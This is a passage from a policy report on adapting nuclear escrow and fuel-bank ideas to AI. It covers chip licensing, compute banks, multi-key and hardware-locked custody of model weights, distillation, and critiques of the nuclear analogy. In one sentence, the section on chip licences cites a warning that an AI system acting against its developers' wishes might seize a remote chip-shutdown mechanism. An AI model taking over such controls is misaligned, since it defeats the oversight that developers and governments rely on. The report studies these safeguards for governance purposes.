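| The chips' owner, with the other side watching | The owner keeps full use of its chips | Leaving costs nothing |
| The other side | The chips stop when their licences expire | A rival gains power over the owner's computing |
| Several parties together | The chips stop unless enough parties agree to renew | Parties may block each other |

The version in which several parties hold keys is the closest to escrow. Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a very large training run might start only after every keyholder had approved it, and compared this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. This would stop one reckless actor from going ahead alone, but it would also give each keyholder a veto over technical progress. Keyholders would also need enough information to judge a run without learning the developer's secrets.

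Requiring every signature is also fragile. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 5 percent chance of being unreachable on a given day. If all five must sign, the system fails on about 23 percent of days. If any three are enough, it fails on about one day in 900, but three keyholders could then license work by another state's rival over that state's objection. Choosing the keyholders would probably be the hardest part of the negotiation.

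An owner that breaks the agreement can keep computing until its licence expires. With 30-day licences, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform up to about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations before its chips stopped. Daily licences would cut this to less than 10²⁵, but then a short failure in the licensing system could halt legitimate work across a country. Expiry still has an advantage over relying on a custodian to destroy the chips, because it doesn't depend on anyone being willing to act.

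The technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips that could resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible within months. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate was made more than a year earlier. Sastry and colleagues warned that criminals, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might take over a mechanism for switching off chips remotely. Many of the chips already in use would also need new hardware before a licence could control them. Until then, physical inspection is the more realistic option.

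### A fuel bank for computing

A guarantee of compute, modelled on uranium fuel banks, could persuade countries to do without unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues say access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses is one benefit that might attract countries to their proposed coalition. Under their proposal, members could also buy and make chips under monitoring. The coalition would normally refuse to sell chips to outsiders and, if necessary, would stop them from renting chips remotely.

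American export controls create demand for such a bank. According to Morrison Foerster, the American rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned businesses there. A Brazilian AI company now depends on Washington's permission to get these chips, much as a Brazilian power company might depend on a foreign supplier of enriched uranium.

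A computing bank could not simply copy the store in Kazakhstan, because idle chips lose value. Ten thousand H100s would have cost about $310 million in 2025. If they lost 30 percent of their value a year, the first year's loss would be more than $90 million, while the IAEA's bank costs an average of $7.5 million a year, including its uranium. It would be cheaper to buy guaranteed priority at working data centres, whose operators could sell the same computing time to other customers until a member needed it.

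The bank would also need chips that no supplier could later restrict. The IAEA insisted on uranium free of such conditions, but the American rule applies to American chips even inside foreign-made equipment. Unless Washington waived that rule for the bank's chips, the bank would be least dependable for a country that had fallen out with the United States.

A computing bank would have more power over its customers than a fuel bank does, because it would lend compute by the hour and could stop at any time, while a fuel bank cannot take back uranium it has delivered. A computing bank could therefore require members to keep their own chips under inspection and cut off those that did not, whereas the IAEA's fuel bank does not require its customers to promise not to enrich uranium. The power to cut members off would also make the offer less reassuring. A country that joined because it feared losing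 access to compute would want someone other than its main supplier to make that decision, under conditions written down in advance.

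## Holding AI model weights in escrow

Model weights, unlike uranium or chips, can be copied. When Iran shipped its uranium to Russia in 2015, it no longer had that uranium. A company that sends its model's weights to a custodian still has the model unless it deletes every other copy, and nobody else can confirm that it has done so.

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes.

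### Four kinds of weight escrow

So far no government appears to have placed a model's weights with a rival or a neutral body. Proposals for doing so use "escrow" and similar words for four different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Whom it reassures, and of what | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Depositing a copy | Testers, that they have the real model; users, that it will outlast its developer | Everything it could do before |
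| Giving up the only copy | Rivals, that the owner cannot use the model | Nothing with that model, if no other copy exists |
| Encrypting the weights with several parties' keys | Each keyholder, that nobody can read the file without the agreed consents | Store the locked file, but not open it alone |
| Controlling the hardware able to run the model | Rivals, that the owner uses the model only on an agreed scale or in agreed ways | Keep the file and use it within those limits |

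Commercial software escrow is a different service. An agent releases a program's source code to customers if the supplier fails, but the arrangement does not restrain the supplier.

Depositing a copy of the weights helps mainly with testing, because a tester can compare the copy's digital fingerprint with that of the model in use. Harack and colleagues suggest a registry of each model's fingerprint, developer and test results. But every extra copy increases the risk of theft. If each of five holders has a 2 percent chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent a year, and a single leak could put the model on computers all over the world.

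Encrypting model weights reassures a rival only if the owner cannot decrypt them alone. *Confidential Model Sharing Protocol for Distributed Transfer Learning and Blockchain-Governed Access* (2026) describes a network whose members publish encrypted models on shared storage. Each owner sets the access rules for its model and keeps the original. This protects the owner from outsiders, but a rival would also want a veto over the owner's access.

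### Two keys for one file

Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement that would provide such a veto, at least until the model had passed its tests:

1. The owner and the checking state inspect the data centre where the owner will train the model, and each supplies an encryption key.
2. The owner trains the model. Before any weights leave the building, the hardware encrypts them with both keys. It has to tell weights from ordinary answers to users, which must stay readable. In a stricter version, a gateway encrypts everything that leaves.
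3. The locked file goes to a neutral data centre for testing. Neither side can read it on the way.
4. If the model passes, the checking state gives the owner its decryption key. The owner opens its own copy, and the checking state never sees the weights.

The finished model serves as collateral until the last step, when the owner receives a readable copy and custody ends. If the owner lost the model before then, it would have to spend time and about $56 million repeating a training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, assuming $2 per chip-hour. A state can ship returned uranium out again, but it can never show that it has given up weights it once held in readable form.

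Harack and colleagues point out that the checking state could withhold its key if the test results were inconsistent, which would press the owner to explain them. But the checking state may be a rival that benefits from keeping the model locked. An agreement would need a deadline for objections and someone to judge them, both of which the 2010 plan to store Iran's uranium in Turkey lacked.

Harack and colleagues mention giving further keys to neutral parties. If any two of three keys opened the file, the neutral keyholder could help the owner override an unfair veto, but could also help the checking state read the owner's model. A safer rule would require the owner's key plus either of the other two.

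Keys also make forfeiture easy. A keyholder whose consent is essential can punish a breach by deleting its key, which makes the model permanently unreadable, whereas a custodian of chips might have to destroy a building. A keyholder could also delete its key by accident, so each party would need a well-guarded backup. Deleting a key doesn't punish an owner that has kept a readable copy of the model.

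*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a simpler version called model locking. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and an oversight body, or several parties together, would hold the key. The laboratory could train and test its model but would need approval to release or move it. The paper acknowledges that model locking would not stop the laboratory from misusing the model internally. It would do more to reassure people worried about theft or a hasty release than a rival government worried about the laboratory itself.

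### Where encryption stops

Encryption can protect model weights in storage or in transit, but running the model requires direct access to their values, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference. The weights are therefore readable somewhere inside the machine, and the parties have to trust the hardware that processes them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the main existing method, confidential computing. Manufacturers build secret keys into a processor, which uses them to encrypt data before sending it to memory. The processor also isolates the model from other software and can prove to a remote user which code it is running. In principle, this could protect a model from training through everyday use, though everyday use is easier to protect.

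Several governments would need stronger protection than current chips provide. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the protection in its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They conclude that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to a machine could undermine any control built into it. If the owner keeps the hardware in its own country, other parties therefore need to monitor the building as well as hold a key.

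Someone could also save an encrypted model and wait for a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Harack and colleagues say that newer encryption methods should resist this but that the most common ones do not. The threat is less serious for weights than for diplomatic secrets because most models would be obsolete by then, though a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might still be dangerous.

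### Weights that only approved chips can read

A group of British-funded proposals would build the lock into the chips themselves. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call the technology flexHEG. It combines the third and fourth arrangements in the table, and would work roughly like this:

1. Manufacturers seal each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that sees everything going in and out.
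2. Before weights leave the enclosure, that processor encrypts them so that only particular other flexHEG devices can decrypt them.
3. The devices log each transfer. They can later prove that a model's weights have "only ever been sent" to the devices on a list.
4. If anyone tampers with an enclosure, it erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

The owner could keep the machines in its own building and use the model every day without holding a readable copy. The devices could also enforce rules, such as running the model only with certain safeguards. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) specify that changing the rules would require approval from enough stakeholders named in advance. These could include rival governments, none of which could then release the weights alone.

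The same lock could let a leading state share a model instead of giving it up. The leader would send the encrypted weights to devices in another country. That country could use the model privately but could not copy or alter it, and the leader could not take it back. A rival might find access to the model more reassuring than a promise that nobody was using it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest such sharing as a way to keep the balance of power steady. They also consider a rule under which the devices would not run a new model until its owner had shared it with certain other states, but think this would be hard without a third party acting like an escrow provider.

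A serious weakness is that the arrangement depends on every device being secure. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking a limit on training would require compromising many devices, but that compromising one might be enough to extract a model. Suppose each device has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised. If 100,000 devices hold the model, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63 percent. With 1,000 devices, it is about 1 percent.

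Factory testing is also much better at catching large frauds than small ones. Aarne and Petrie propose examining a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. By their calculation, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single one.

These figures support keeping the most dangerous models in very few places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends this, but because inspectors monitoring how people use a model have to monitor every copy, which is practical only if the weights stay at a few known sites. It warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop.

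The chips would take years too. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, but estimated that new chips with the devices built in would replace ordinary chips in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. If work began in December 2026, the replacement would be complete between 2030 and 2034. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster, though probably less secure.

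Another approach avoids having a complete file. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant holds and runs only part of a model. The parts keep changing together, so pieces collected at different times do not fit together, but the model still works as before. The design assumes that most participants are honest and that any group of attackers has much less computing power than the whole system needs. These assumptions may suit a network of many small firms, but they fit the United States and China badly, because two participants cannot form an honest majority if one cheats, and each has a great deal of computing power.

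### Why training has to begin inside

All these locks control only the copies made after the lock was in place. If a developer trains a model in its own data centre and then hands it over for encryption, inspecting the encrypted file cannot show that the developer kept no unencrypted copy.

A search will not establish whether copies of the weights remain outside escrow, since a 2-terabyte drive could be anywhere. An honest developer might also have forgotten a backup, as laboratories forgot vials of smallpox virus.

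Handing over model weights also reveals little about the owner's intentions. A state that ships out uranium loses that uranium even if it intends to cheat. An owner that hands over model weights and secretly keeps a copy loses nothing, while an honest owner loses the use of its model. Cheats may therefore be more willing to agree. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the owner would cheat. If all cheats would accept the deal but only half of honest owners would, then among 100 such owners, 30 cheats and 35 honest owners would accept. Acceptance should therefore raise the rival's estimate from 30 to about 46 percent.

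Exclusive custody is therefore credible only if the owner trains the model inside the controlled facility from the start. Training usually begins with random numbers, which are useless to a thief, so there is no earlier model to copy. If the parties inspect the building before training starts and control everything that leaves it, they don't have to prove that no earlier copy exists.

Petrie and colleagues describe one form the records might take, in which the processor beside each chip would issue a receipt listing the inputs and outputs of every piece of work. Inspectors, or other flexHEG devices, could trace a finished model's receipts back to its random starting point and combine them with the log of transfers. The work recorded in a site's receipts should also add up to the site's total capacity. If it falls short, the site may have used the remaining capacity for undeclared work, such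 as training a second model.

The controls have to last for the whole training run. Developers save snapshots during training so that they can resume after a fault, and a snapshot from the final week may be nearly as useful as the finished model. A similar problem arises if the run starts from an existing model rather than from random numbers. A developer might bring in an older model that took 90 percent of the total computing and finish it under supervision. If the developer still had a copy of the older model outside, it would need only the last 10 percent of the computing to produce something very similar.

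An agreement on exclusive custody could therefore cover only models that developers had not yet begun to train. For existing models, governments would have to rely on promises, limits on hardware and waiting for newer models to overtake them. Until then, each side would have an unknown number of copies of its best model.

### Rebuilding a model without its weights

Even perfect custody of the weights leaves the owner with the knowledge of how it made them. It can train the model again if it has the code, the data and enough chips elsewhere. The time this would take is the nearest equivalent to breakout time for uranium. The table assumes a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, and 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day from each H100:

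| H100s outside custody | Time to repeat the training | Time if better methods cut the work to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | About 10 months |

Losing the weights is a minor inconvenience for an owner who can train a replacement on 100,000 other chips. Custody of weights would therefore have to come with a limit on the computing power the owner keeps, much as the 2015 deal limited the uranium Iran could keep. The limit would have to fall as better training methods reduced the computing power needed.

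Other people can imitate a model without its code by distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a working draft circulated through the internet standards body IETF, warns that protecting the weight files is not enough, because detailed outputs and internal data can also reveal valuable parts of a model.

Distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers, is hard to prevent by limiting outgoing data. If a facility allowed out only 1 megabit a second, copying 2 terabytes of model weights would take about six months, and the guards would have a good chance of noticing. A billion words of answers would take up about 6 gigabytes and get out in about 13 hours. Distillation still takes computing power, and the imitation may be worse than the original. But an owner that can put unlimited questions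 to its escrowed model can gradually build a substitute outside. Tighter limits on questions would prevent this but also make the model less useful to the owner.

### When someone publishes the weights

Custody of a model ends once its weights become public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says such models "come with no undo button". People can download the weights, copy them indefinitely and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A licence can forbid some uses but is hard to enforce. The paper cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibit.

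If a company in a third country, outside the agreement, publishes an equally capable model, locking up the original no longer keeps that capability from anyone. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If the gap stays in that range, weights are a poor long-term deposit, since they could lose most of their value within two years. An agreement to keep a capability scarce would also have to bind developers who publish their models, and they may see no reason to join.

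The open release of comparable models could be grounds for ending custody. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that it is still unclear which conditions should determine when states relax limits on AI. A fixed date is simple but takes no account of danger, and the parties could argue over a safety test. Harack and colleagues suggest that owners of secret algorithms might have to reveal them after a few years, once open models have caught up. By the same logic, a custodian could return a model's weights once comparable ones were freely available, because keeping them locked would no longer protect anyone. The parties would still need to agree on what counted as comparable.

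### Is uranium the wrong comparison?

Critics think these problems show that nuclear controls are a bad model for AI altogether. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) made the case early. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, gives three main reasons:

- AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology has a few large applications and one overwhelming military one.
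- Nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. AI has no equivalent. Models are easy to copy, smugglers have moved advanced chips to China, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.
- Having even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

The commentary favors building on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. It adds that if open models are good enough for most business and military work, states will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and controls on those chips will be less effective.

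The argument about copying is decisive against the simplest form of weight escrow, in which an owner hands over a finished model and promises that it has no other copy. The argument is much weaker against control of hardware because, as Harack and colleagues point out, AI cannot run without hardware, however many copies of a model exist.

A state that kept a secret copy of a model's weights might still be unable to use it on a scale that changed the balance of power, because running a large model takes many chips. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a 2-terabyte model would take 25 of them. If each group of 25 could run 100 AI agents at a time (an invented figure), a million agents would need 250,000 chips, too many to hide easily at one site.

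The critics' third point supports this reply. Partial control of bomb material often gives little reassurance, because the last tenth of a uranium stock may still be enough for a bomb. But a state that gives up nine-tenths of its chips can run only about a tenth as many agents, so if the value of AI does rise gradually, partial control of the hardware gives partial reassurance.

The critics are more convincing about how long this will last. Other countries may learn to make advanced chips, and better software will get more out of each chip. They argue that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and that what matters is how it uses that time. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, takes a middle position. It treats the nuclear record as a useful warning about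 unrestrained competition and a useful example of how states can stigmatise dangerous behaviour.

Limits on hardware also do little to prevent harms that require only one copy of a model. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks a 2-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, and it then fits on seven H100s. Control of the large data centres could reassure a government that fears a rival will deploy millions of AI workers or soldiers, but it would do very little for one that fears terrorists will steal a model and ask it for help with a biological weapon.
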